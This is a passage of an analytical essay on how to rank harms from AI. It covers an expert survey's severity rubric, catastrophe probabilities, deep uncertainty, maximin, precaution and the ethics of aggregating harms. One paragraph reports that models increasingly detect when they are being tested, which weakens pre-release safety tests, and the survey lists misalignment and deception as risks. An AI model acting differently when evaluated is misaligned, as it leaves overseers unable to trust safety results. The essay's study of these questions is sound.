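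A rubric described each level for ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Four of the ten are outlined below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities | Small leak of basic data |
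| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Up to 1,000 people identifiable |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Up to 1 million people identifiable |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Over 1 million people affected |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Democracy collapses worldwide | Privacy disappears worldwide |

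These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

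"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The order within the top five means little, because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth and all the intervals overlap. Those intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts, but experts as a group could be wrong by more than that.

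The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, the average severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to 7% for competitive dynamics. With the same mitigations, it was 12% for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. It stayed at or above 5% for every risk. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind. The survey also did not ask how tractable each risk is.

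A catastrophe here can mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so a 21% chance of catastrophe is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on whichever area was easiest to quantify, such as money. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Adding up the estimates for the 18 risks would also be a mistake, because one disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon, could fall under several of them.

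The panel's estimates may also be too high. Its members were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Of the 826 people invited through channels the team could track, 163 completed the survey. The panel was 68% male, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America. The experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, which the averages don't show. On the other hand, they gave their answers in autumn 2025, and models have become much more capable since then.

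In a separate question, everyone on the panel could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth, but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked vivid risks outside their own field, or that the rubric missed some of what they cared about.

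The rubric probably explains at least part of the result for overreliance. None of its ten areas covers loneliness, emotional dependence or the loss of skills. One expert who chose overreliance feared a gradual loss of judgement that would be very hard to reverse once institutions had come to depend on AI. The UN test includes whether a harm can be remedied, but the rubric mentions reversibility only for environmental damage. Someone who ranks risks by the panel's severity scores therefore gives little weight to the loss this expert feared.

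The ratings for the welfare of AI systems are unusable. No area of the rubric covers harm to AI systems, so experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which many found difficult. One expert thought the risk was almost certainly zero, but that if models could suffer, their suffering might far exceed that of all factory farming. Another was thinking of the harm to humans if people wrongly came to believe that models have feelings. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main figures and warn against reading the low scores as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant. The survey probably undercounts harm to animals too, because the rubric doesn't cover that either.

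### Two problems with the experts' scale

In the rubric, a catastrophe begins at one million deaths or $100 billion. If harms at the same threshold are equally bad, one death is as bad as the loss of $100,000. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of $14.2 million per death, which is 142 times as high. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to only about 7,000 deaths, which would be level 4 in the rubric. An AI-assisted attack that killed 900,000 people would also be level 4, one level below a $100 billion loss, although those deaths would count as almost $13 trillion.

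The implied price of a death also differs between levels. Level 3 begins at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at 100 casualties or $100 million. If "casualties" means deaths, both thresholds imply $1 million per death, ten times the figure for level 5.

Saeri and colleagues do not present their thresholds as an exchange rate, and they warn that the harms described at a given level may not be equally severe. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Set against a million deaths, the lower figure would have implied $10,000 a death. The warning is fair, but the averages still depend on the harms at each level being equally severe. An expert who imagines a $100 billion loss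 and one who imagines a million deaths both put their points on level 5. This probably moves risks that mainly cost money up the ranking relative to risks that mainly kill.

Averaging severity levels can also hide large differences in expected deaths. Suppose one risk has an even chance of ending at level 1 or level 5, and another is certain to end at level 3. Both have an average severity of 3. But the second would kill at most 99 people, while the first has a 50% chance of killing at least a million. Its expected death toll is therefore at least 500,000, more than 5,000 times as high. The average treats the steps between levels as equal, even though level 4 alone covers everything from about a hundred deaths to a million.

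This affects the published ranking. False information is in the top five by average severity, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. Misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals or values) and governance failure are not in the top five, but their chances of catastrophe are higher, at about 17% and 14%. Saeri and colleagues report both measures, so readers who care mainly about the worst outcomes can rank by the chance of catastrophe instead. Power centralisation then moves ahead of competitive dynamics, and false information drops out of the top five.

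### Harms with no common measure

Some people would object to this arithmetic because they think some harms are incommensurable, meaning that no single unit can measure both. A well-known argument suggests they are right. Someone might be asked which would be worse, losing £2,000 to a fraudster or appearing in a faked sexual picture that colleagues see. After careful thought, they judge neither to be worse. If the two were equally bad, raising the loss to £2,001 would make the fraud worse, but most people would still judge neither to be worse. So the harms were not equal to begin with, and no pair of numbers can represent them, because one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another.

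One reply is that the person does not know which harm is worse, or that "worse" is a vague word. That may be right, and it is hard to tell the explanations apart. But even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the harms can never be compared, because the difficulty arises only for losses between two extremes. Almost everyone would rather lose £1 than have the picture go round the office, and many would accept the picture if the alternative were losing their home.

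Orwat and colleagues object more specifically to measuring violations of fundamental rights. They accept that a regulator can use numbers to set a threshold and check whether a system meets it, and that a developer can use them to compare two designs. But they argue that a score has an "aura of objective truth" that hides the political decisions behind it. It can also change what people take a right to mean. A company that tracks one measure of fairness may come to think that fairness is nothing more than that measure. Problems without a measure get less attention. A company that tests its hiring software for bias, for instance, may overlook bias in how managers use the results. And since AI companies hold most of the information about how much harm their systems do, outsiders can rarely check a severity score.

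These are good reasons to publish the assumptions behind a number and to keep looking for what it misses, but weaker reasons to have no numbers. Orwat and colleagues also make a more fundamental objection, that a scale suggests a right can be partly given up. In their view, accepting that a certain percentage of people will suffer a violation means denying those people equal moral worth. Some philosophers go further and treat rights as limits that no total benefit can override. But any hiring system, with or without AI, will treat some applicants unfairly, and an employer who uses one accepts this whether or not they estimate the percentage.

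The same reply applies to refusing to use numbers at all. Somebody still has to divide the budget, and how they divide it implies a view of which harms matter more. Orwat and colleagues themselves point out that sorting risks into high and low, or into traffic-light colours, also involves weighing rights against each other.

Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency is ending its long-standing practice of putting a monetary value on health gains when it sets air pollution limits. The agency still decides how much illness to accept when it chooses how strict each limit will be, but without the figure, outsiders will find it harder to see how much weight it gave to health. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's decision raises a similar difficulty. The Commission says it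 can still pay special attention to children without doubling the value of their lives. That may be sensible, but nobody can then tell how much extra weight it gives to a child's safety.

However, a decision reveals only a limit on the hidden weight. Suppose a manager can prevent either 40 sexual deepfakes or ten bleeds, and chooses to prevent the deepfakes. If severity was the only reason, the manager must think that one deepfake is at least a quarter as bad as one bleed, but might think it is ten times as bad.

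An analyst who takes incommensurability seriously can use a range of weights instead of a single one. Suppose that, after consulting the people affected, the analyst finds it reasonable to count a deepfake as anything from a tenth to a half as bad as a bleed. (These numbers are invented too.) Then 200 deepfakes are as bad as 20 to 100 bleeds, so they rank above ten bleeds at every weight in the range. Ten deepfakes are as bad as one to five bleeds, so they rank below ten bleeds at every weight. Forty deepfakes are as bad as 4 to 20 bleeds, so the analyst should report that the order depends on a weight reasonable people disagree about.

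## Ranking harms when the evidence is weak

After deciding how bad a deepfake is compared with a bleed, an analyst still has to estimate how likely each one is. The chatbot company could estimate this for the warfarin question by checking a sample of its answers and following up with the people who received them. Nobody can do that for a pandemic engineered with the help of AI, because one has never happened.

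### Expected harm

The usual way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

Expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … + (pₙ × hₙ)

Here h₁ is the harm of the first outcome, p₁ is its probability, and so on for all n outcomes. In the invented warfarin case, ten people bled for every 1,000 wrong answers. Suppose eight of those bleeds are mild, at 10 points of harm each, and two are severe, at 500 each. A wrong answer then has an expected harm of (0.008 × 10) + (0.002 × 500) = 1.08 points, and nearly all of it comes from the severe bleeds.

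Ranking by expected harm makes sense when there is good evidence for the probabilities and the list of outcomes omits nothing important. The severity scores must also measure how much worse one harm is than another, not just which is worse. It also helps if the risk recurs often, because the average harm is then close to the expected harm.

An average can leave out important differences between risks that do not recur. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes three bets that are each worth 4.5 on average: a coin toss between winning 10 and losing 1, a coin toss between winning 1,000,010 and losing 1,000,001, and a lottery with a one in a million chance of winning about 5.5 million and otherwise a loss of 1. Few people would be indifferent between these. Defenders of expected value reply that it follows from plausible axioms of rational choice,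 and that people who go by it do better in the long run. The long-run argument is strong for drug advice, which a chatbot gives thousands of times a day, but weak for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

### When nobody can defend a probability

The larger difficulty is deep uncertainty, in which nobody can defend a single probability. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can name the outcomes but not their probabilities. Sunstein adds a middle case, bounded uncertainty, where they know only that a probability falls within a range, such as 10% to 20%. Uncertainty can arise because an event is unprecedented, because the parts of a system interact in unpredictable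 ways, or because too many factors affect the result, and all three causes plausibly apply to AI catastrophes.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that this kind of uncertainty exists. They argue that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign, whether or not they can state them. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers. That doesn't make the dogs well informed. He asks on what basis anyone could choose among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years.

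*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a stronger version of this doubt from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from very advanced AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. That goes too far if it means that every number is as good as any other, since it would be a mistake to put the chance of human extinction next year at 99%. But the range of estimates that can't be ruled out in this way can be very wide.

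Published forecasts seem to disagree more than they do, because they describe different events over different periods. The 272 experts gave far higher chances of catastrophe than forecasting tournaments did, partly because the experts' definition included a loss of $100 billion. A longer period also raises the figure. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. If the yearly risk were constant from 2022, when the tournament took place, until 2100, the risk in any five years would be about 0.2%. One person could therefore give both figures and also think a $100 billion loss quite likely.

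There is no good reason to think the yearly risk is constant, though, and forecasts from 2022 predate ChatGPT. Matching the definitions and dates would shrink the gap but probably not close it, because specialists and skilled forecasters also tend to disagree about extreme outcomes.

### A certain harm and an uncertain catastrophe

Suppose an organisation can prevent only one of two harms, and preventing either would cost the same. Harm X is certain to happen and would do 1,000 units of damage. Harm Y would do 1,000,000 units, but forecasters put its probability anywhere between 0.01% and 1%, so its expected damage is between 100 and 10,000 units. (The numbers are invented.) Which harm ranks first depends on how the organisation deals with that range.

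| Rule | Cost of Y under the rule | Which comes first | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the range | 5,050 | Y | Every probability in the range is equally plausible |
| Midpoint in orders of magnitude | 1,000 | Tie | A typical estimate is a better guide than an average |
| Worst case (maximin) | 1,000,000 | Y | Only the worst outcome matters |
| Lower bound | 100 | X | A danger counts only as far as the evidence firmly supports it |

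Choosing the midpoint isn't neutral, because the range has two midpoints and they rank the harms differently. Halfway between 0.01% and 1% is 0.505%, which puts Y well ahead. The other midpoint is 0.1%, which is ten times the lowest estimate and a tenth of the highest, and there the two harms tie. Sunstein objects to treating all the probabilities as equally likely at all. If people have no information about which is right, they have no reason to think the odds are even, so the assumption is as arbitrary as any other.

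Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the organisation prevents X, it could still lose 1,000,000 units. If it prevents Y, it will lose 1,000. It should therefore prevent Y, even if the chance of Y were one in a billion. A milder version calculates expected loss using the highest probability in the range, instead of assuming the worst outcome. Y's expected loss is then 10,000 units, so Y still comes first, but X would come first if the highest estimate of Y's probability were below 0.1%.

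Someone who uses the lower bound will not put Y first until evidence raises the lowest estimate above 0.1%. For an event that has never happened, there may be no such evidence until it happens.

Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when uncertainty is bounded. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without knowing any probabilities. The same method cannot settle the choice between X and Y, because the range for Y runs from below 1,000 units to above it. But it does narrow the dispute to whether the probability of Y is more than one in 1,000.

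### When to plan for the worst case

Sunstein illustrates the case for maximin with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads either to $100 or to being shot. Option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would take B. Gardiner draws on John Rawls, who thought maximin suited situations in which the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

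For a ranking of AI harms, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because the organisation has to let X happen to prevent Y. If the 1,000 units are pounds, it may not mind much, but if they are deaths, it can hardly claim to care little about them. Sunstein makes a similar point about AI as a whole, arguing that eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and money.

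Economists have long objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. It would make someone reject a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a one in a million chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes known probabilities, whereas maximin is meant for cases without them. His reply works when nothing is known about the probability, but not when the probability is known to fall within a narrow range. If every forecaster put the probability of Y between 0.0001% and 0.001%, its expected harm would be at most 10 units, but maximin would still prioritise Y over X.

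Following maximin can also use up the whole budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many serious but smaller hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If the society pays to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the rest. Someone working through a catalogue of AI risks faces much the same problem, because one can imagine most of the entries leading to catastrophe.

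In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive in four situations. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that preventing it is worthwhile on expected value alone, so regulators don't need maximin to justify prevention. The rule makes a difference in the other two, where regulators cannot assign probabilities or where extreme outcomes are more likely than usual.

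Sunstein's 2024 essay gives a fuller version of this defence. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option has a far larger upside, and caution doesn't require giving up a great deal. Regulators can often judge roughly whether these conditions hold without knowing any probabilities. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples. A piece in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues less hesitantly that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. Sunstein's conditions are the better guide, because they require a regulator to find out what the precaution would sacrifice. Extra testing before a model's release could well meet them, but a ban on all chatbots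 that discuss medicine probably would not.

### Weak and strong precaution

Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before the evidence for it is firm. The best-known weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, is stronger. It covers any threat to health or the environment, does not mention cost, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) also identifies a "super-strong" version, which would block an activity until there is scientific proof that the damage will not occur, a higher standard than criminal courts require.

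*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports a finer division of the principle into four versions, by the law professor Richard Stewart. For a companion chatbot that may be making its users lonelier, the mildest version would only stop the developer from using the uncertainty as an argument against all regulation. The second would limit use to well below the level at which studies had found problems. The third would require the best available safeguards unless the developer could show that there was no appreciable risk. The strictest would keep the product off the market until the developer had shown this.

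Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle but rejects strong ones, because precautions carry risks too. A rule that regulators must prevent every possible harm would forbid them both to allow a product and to ban it. If a company stops its chatbot from answering questions about medicines, the chatbot will no longer give wrong advice about warfarin, but a woman on warfarin whom it would have correctly warned about ibuprofen may now take it without asking anyone. Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. In this example, they would hear about a bleed caused by the chatbot's bad advice because it would make the news, but they would overlook one that its warning could have prevented.

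In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) replies that shifting the burden of proof is valuable because it makes firms research the risks of their own products. This is a good answer to who should gather the evidence, and it matters for AI because developers hold most of the data. But it doesn't help a regulator weigh the harm to patients who would go without advice.

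*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI, arguing that the threat of human extinction could, in theory, require precautionary regulation under international law because scientists have not settled how large the threat is. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) is more sceptical of the principle. Many people who work on AI welfare would take low-cost precautions for any system with a significant probability of being able to suffer. But researchers disagree about what would count as a sign of consciousness and whether such signs apply to AI at all, so they cannot say with confidence whether a system meets that threshold. The organisation choosing between X and Y has the same problem with its threshold of one in 1,000.

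Developers have already taken precautions of the weaker kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers had no proof that the models were dangerous, and they released them with the safeguards in place.

### How much evidence is enough

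The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. They should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

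Rudner argued that scientists who only report a probability, and leave the decision to someone else, still have to decide when the evidence for that probability is good enough. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists looking at the same rat liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours, and anyone classifying a borderline slide risks either a false alarm or a missed danger. The researchers who coded the case of the dog that was put down faced the same choice, and they assumed the worst.

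The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a suspected harm of this kind. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of those users show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. This alone does not show that the apps are the cause, since people who are becoming lonelier may use them more. A regulator could act on the suspicion or require proof first.

Let p be the probability that the apps cause the harm, M the loss from missing a real harm, and F the loss from a false alarm. If a measure would prevent the whole harm, acting has the lower expected loss when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F ÷ (F + M). Suppose that missing the harm would mean a loss of 90 points, and that an unnecessary reminder to take a break would mean a loss of 10, mostly from annoyance. The regulator should then require the reminder if p is above 10%. An unnecessary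 ban would take comfort away from many people, so suppose it would mean a loss of 210 points. The regulator should then impose the ban only if p is above 70%. A regulator who thinks there is a 40% chance that the apps cause loneliness should require the reminder but not impose the ban.

By the same formula, a company that won't add even a reminder until it is 95% sure one is needed is treating an unnecessary reminder as 19 times as bad as the loneliness a reminder might have prevented. Few people would defend that ratio if it were made explicit.

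Kaivanto applies similar reasoning to AI regulation and adds the option of waiting. If wrongly blocking a technology would do far less harm than wrongly allowing it, the regulator should block it. If wrongly blocking it would do far more harm, the regulator should allow it. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. Waiting is worthwhile only if the science can help to distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones. If it cannot, the regulator should avoid whichever mistake would be worse. Kaivanto favours limited trials under supervision, which reduce the harm from a mistake while the regulator learns. These trials are easier to arrange for a single hospital's chatbot than for a general-purpose model.

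People can agree on every fact about X and Y and still rank them differently, because they disagree about which of these errors is worse. Those who put documented harms first mainly want to avoid spending money on a danger that turns out to be imaginary, and accept that they may miss a real one, so they lean towards the lower bound for Y. Those who put plausible catastrophes first would rather have many false alarms than one missed disaster, so they lean towards maximin.

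Casper and colleagues argue that a high bar for evidence leads people to systematically neglect some risks, because companies choose what to disclose and effects on society are harder to measure than a model's test scores. The Challenger space shuttle had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, which made the engineers' warnings easier to ignore. They also note that a doctor told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The tobacco parallel shows that an industry can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong for AI. The point about disclosure is more persuasive, since a harm may be undocumented only because the company with the data has not published it.

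People who call for evidence differ in how much they require. Bommasani and 16 co-authors, quoted by Casper and colleagues, want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". This fits the formula, since a drastic measure does more damage if the alarm is false. Demands for proof can also be used to oppose action on present harms. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre, opposed action on discrimination by AI on the grounds that there had been no "massive evidence" of it.

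The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects accumulates slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report describes the evidence as robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but limited to modelling, laboratory studies and theory for some future risks. A clean result in a pre-release test is also weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, because models more often detect that they are being tested. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say whether acting too early is worse than waiting too long.

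Casper and colleagues propose easing the dilemma by starting with rules that produce evidence. They distinguish limits on what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they go about it, and compare the second kind to nutrition labels on food. The example of X and Y shows roughly what evidence can be worth. Suppose the true probability of Y is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, and a study could find out which. Without the study, the organisation prevents Y and avoids an expected 5,050 units of harm. With it, the organisation prevents Y if the probability is 1%, avoiding 10,000, and X if it is 0.01%, avoiding 1,000, for an average of 5,500. The study is therefore worth up to 450 units of avoided harm, provided it finishes before Y can happen. The even odds are as arbitrary as before, but a rule requiring developers to report their test results imposes little burden if the danger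 proves imaginary, so it takes little evidence to justify.

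## Adding up harms across people, and when rights come first

Test results can show how likely a harm is, and a severity scale can show how bad it is for one victim. Someone ranking harms still has to decide how to combine losses to different people. They could add the losses up, give more weight to losses suffered by people who are already badly off, or treat one person's large loss as outweighing any number of small losses to others.

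Suppose four harms would each cost the same to prevent, and an organisation can afford to prevent only one. Wellbeing is scored from 0 to 100, where 0 is death, 20 is a hard life and 70 is a good one. All the numbers are invented.

| Harm | People who lose | Wellbeing before | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong answers from a chatbot | 1,000,000 | 70 | 1 |
| B. Sexual deepfakes | 5,000 | 70 | 60 |
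| C. Poor service from a benefits agency's chatbot | 50,000 badly-off people | 20 | 10 |
| D. A 2% chance of an engineered pandemic | 1,000,000, drawn at random from 100 million | 70 | 70 |

### Adding up every loss

The simplest rule adds up everyone's expected losses. The total is 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 points for A, 5,000 × 60 = 300,000 for B, and 50,000 × 10 = 500,000 for C. D would cause a loss of 1,000,000 × 70 = 70,000,000 points if it happened, so at a 2% probability its expected loss is 1,400,000. The order is D, A, C, B. D comes first only if its probability is above 1,000,000 ÷ 70,000,000, or about 1.43%. At 1%, its expected loss would be 700,000 points, which puts it behind A, and forecasts of catastrophes often differ by far more than the gap between 1% and 2%.

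One reason to add up harms across people is that it gives the same loss the same weight, whoever suffers it. Another is that it gives the expected answer in a well-known case from the philosopher John Taurek. The tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Nearly everyone would save the five, and the obvious reason is that five deaths are worse than one.

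The rule looks much worse when one person's grave loss is weighed against many trivial ones. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) imagines a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. If there are enough headaches, the total favours letting Ann die. Similarly, A ranks above B because 60 people who lose a point each count for as much as one victim of a deepfake. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis's observation that when two people in a room have toothache, nobody there suffers twice the pain. Philosophers call the underlying idea the separateness of persons.

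Lewis's observation is true but proves little, since nobody on the rock dies five times either. Defenders of adding up harms can also point to everyday risks. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that nearly all useful activity risks seriously harming someone. A town that builds a bridge to ease traffic accepts that the work might kill somebody. If small benefits to many people could never justify a risk of grave harm to one, the town could not build the bridge.

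That is a good answer when nobody knows who will suffer, but it is less convincing when the victim is a particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which someone must either let an innocent person suffer electric shocks or interrupt a sports broadcast that millions of people are enjoying. Some defenders of adding up harms reply that we should compare general rules, not single acts, and that the rules with the best results would require saving the person.

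### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a loss of a given size matters more when it falls on someone already badly off. One way to quantify this is to value wellbeing by its square root, so that each extra point adds less than the one before. A fall from 70 to 69 then lowers the value by about 0.06, and a fall from 20 to 10 lowers it by about 1.31. Each point lost counts a little over twice as much for the victims of C as for those of A.

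Multiplying by the number of people gives about 60,000 for A and 65,500 for C. Each victim of B falls from 70 to 10, a loss of 5.20 per person and 26,000 altogether. Someone who dies loses the square root of 70, about 8.37, so D comes to 2% × 1,000,000 × 8.37, or about 167,300. The order is now D, C, A, B.

Two cases from Derek Parfit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, support this view. In the first, we can either spare a person called Blue 100 days of pain or spare many others ten days each. Parfit expects most people to help Blue, even if the others would suffer more days in total. In the second, everyone will suffer 100 days, and the choice is between sparing Blue all 100 and sparing everybody ten. Parfit thinks it would clearly be wrong to favour Blue in this case if there are many others. Helping Blue prevents 100 days of pain in both cases, so the size of the benefit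 cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is that Blue is worse off than the others only in the first case.

However, giving priority to the worse off still adds up small losses, and only changes how much each one counts. If A affected 10% more people, it would move back ahead of C. This rule also ranks deepfakes last, so it won't satisfy anyone who thought it absurd to rank them below a million small annoyances. The ranking also depends on using a square root. With a logarithm, a fall to zero would be infinitely bad, so D would come first however unlikely it was.

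A harder problem arises when a risk affects only one person. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that will certainly leave her at 50 and one with an even chance of leaving her at 81 or at 25. The second has the higher average, 53. But its average square root is 7.00, compared with 7.07 for the first, so under the rule, her doctor should prefer the first. Since nobody else is involved, it is hard to see whom the doctor would be giving priority to.

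A prioritarian can reply by working out each person's expected wellbeing first and then taking the square root. This judgement is ex ante, meaning it is based on people's prospects, whereas an ex post judgement is based on the losses they actually suffer. On the ex ante version, the doctor may recommend the second treatment. But this version also halves the weight of D, from about 167,300 to 83,700, because it treats D as a tiny loss of prospects for each of 100 million people who are doing well. D still ranks first at a probability of 2%. At 1.5% it would fall behind C on the ex ante version and stay well ahead on the ex post one. The ex post version fits the idea behind priority better, because it counts the million people who would end up with nothing, but anyone who adopts it must accept the odd advice to the patient.

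### The largest individual complaint

Scanlon's theory, contractualism, rules out adding up harms across people. It holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People can object only on their own behalf, and each person's objection is weighed against one other person's at a time, so a thousand small objections never add up to a large one. The best principle is the one that makes the strongest individual objection as weak as possible.

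If complaints depend on final losses, D comes first with 70 points, followed by B with 60, C with 10 and A with one. Counting from where each victim starts would not change this order. The number of victims does not affect the order either, so D would come first even if it killed only one person.

The theory is appealing when we consider what the organisation could say to a victim. If it prevented A and ignored B, it would have to tell a woman whose life a deepfake had ruined that other people's annoyances mattered more, though none of those people had lost anything comparable. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, argues that people have good reason to live by standards that take everyone's reasons into account. He contrasts this with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's view that a principle must be acceptable to each person by that person's own values. On Gaus's view, someone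 who thought benefit claimants undeserving could block any duty to improve the service in C. Scanlon replies that this shows no respect for the people who need the help.

Taurek's swimmers are a problem for Scanlon because each of the six has the same complaint about being left to drown, which might seem to make tossing a coin the fair solution. Many contractualists reply that the complaint of the swimmer on the second rock balances that of one of the five, and that the other four then break the tie. If the lifeguard tossed a coin anyway, each of those four could object that their presence had made no difference. Critics such as Michael Otsuka doubt that this argument avoids combining people's complaints.

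Even if it does, it works only for ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, based on Parfit, of a choice between one person suffering agony for 100 years and a million people suffering it for 100 years less a day. The single person has the larger complaint, so under the rule it is better for the million to suffer. A contractualist can accept this, or say that the two complaints are practically equal and let the numbers break the tie. But an extra day of agony is a serious harm, and anyone who ignores it needs to explain which differences are too large to ignore.

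Scanlon now says that his formulation has "some serious problems". One is that comparing complaints seems to require enormous sacrifices from comfortable people, because someone in desperate need nearly always has the larger complaint. He answers that the people who would go without help also have to live with the result, so a fair assessment must also consider whether they have reason to accept it. This is a reasonable defence of a demanding duty, but it doesn't solve the problem of numbers. An AI product can affect five people or five million, and an organisation can hardly plan its budget with a rule that treats both cases the same.

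### Counting only comparable claims

Limited aggregation is a compromise between adding up all harms across people and adding up none. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two judgements many people share. They would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm.

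*On Limited Aggregation* sets out his rule, under which everyone with something at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker then adds up the strength of the claims that count on each side and helps the side with the larger total.

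Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and for simplicity that strength is the size of the loss. Setting D aside for now, the claims in A are only a sixtieth as strong as those in B, so they don't count and B wins. The claims in C are a sixth as strong as those in B, so they count, and C wins by 500,000 to 300,000. The claims in A are exactly a tenth as strong as those in C, so they also count, and A wins by 1,000,000 to 500,000. C therefore beats B, B beats A, and A beats C, so none of the three ranks first.

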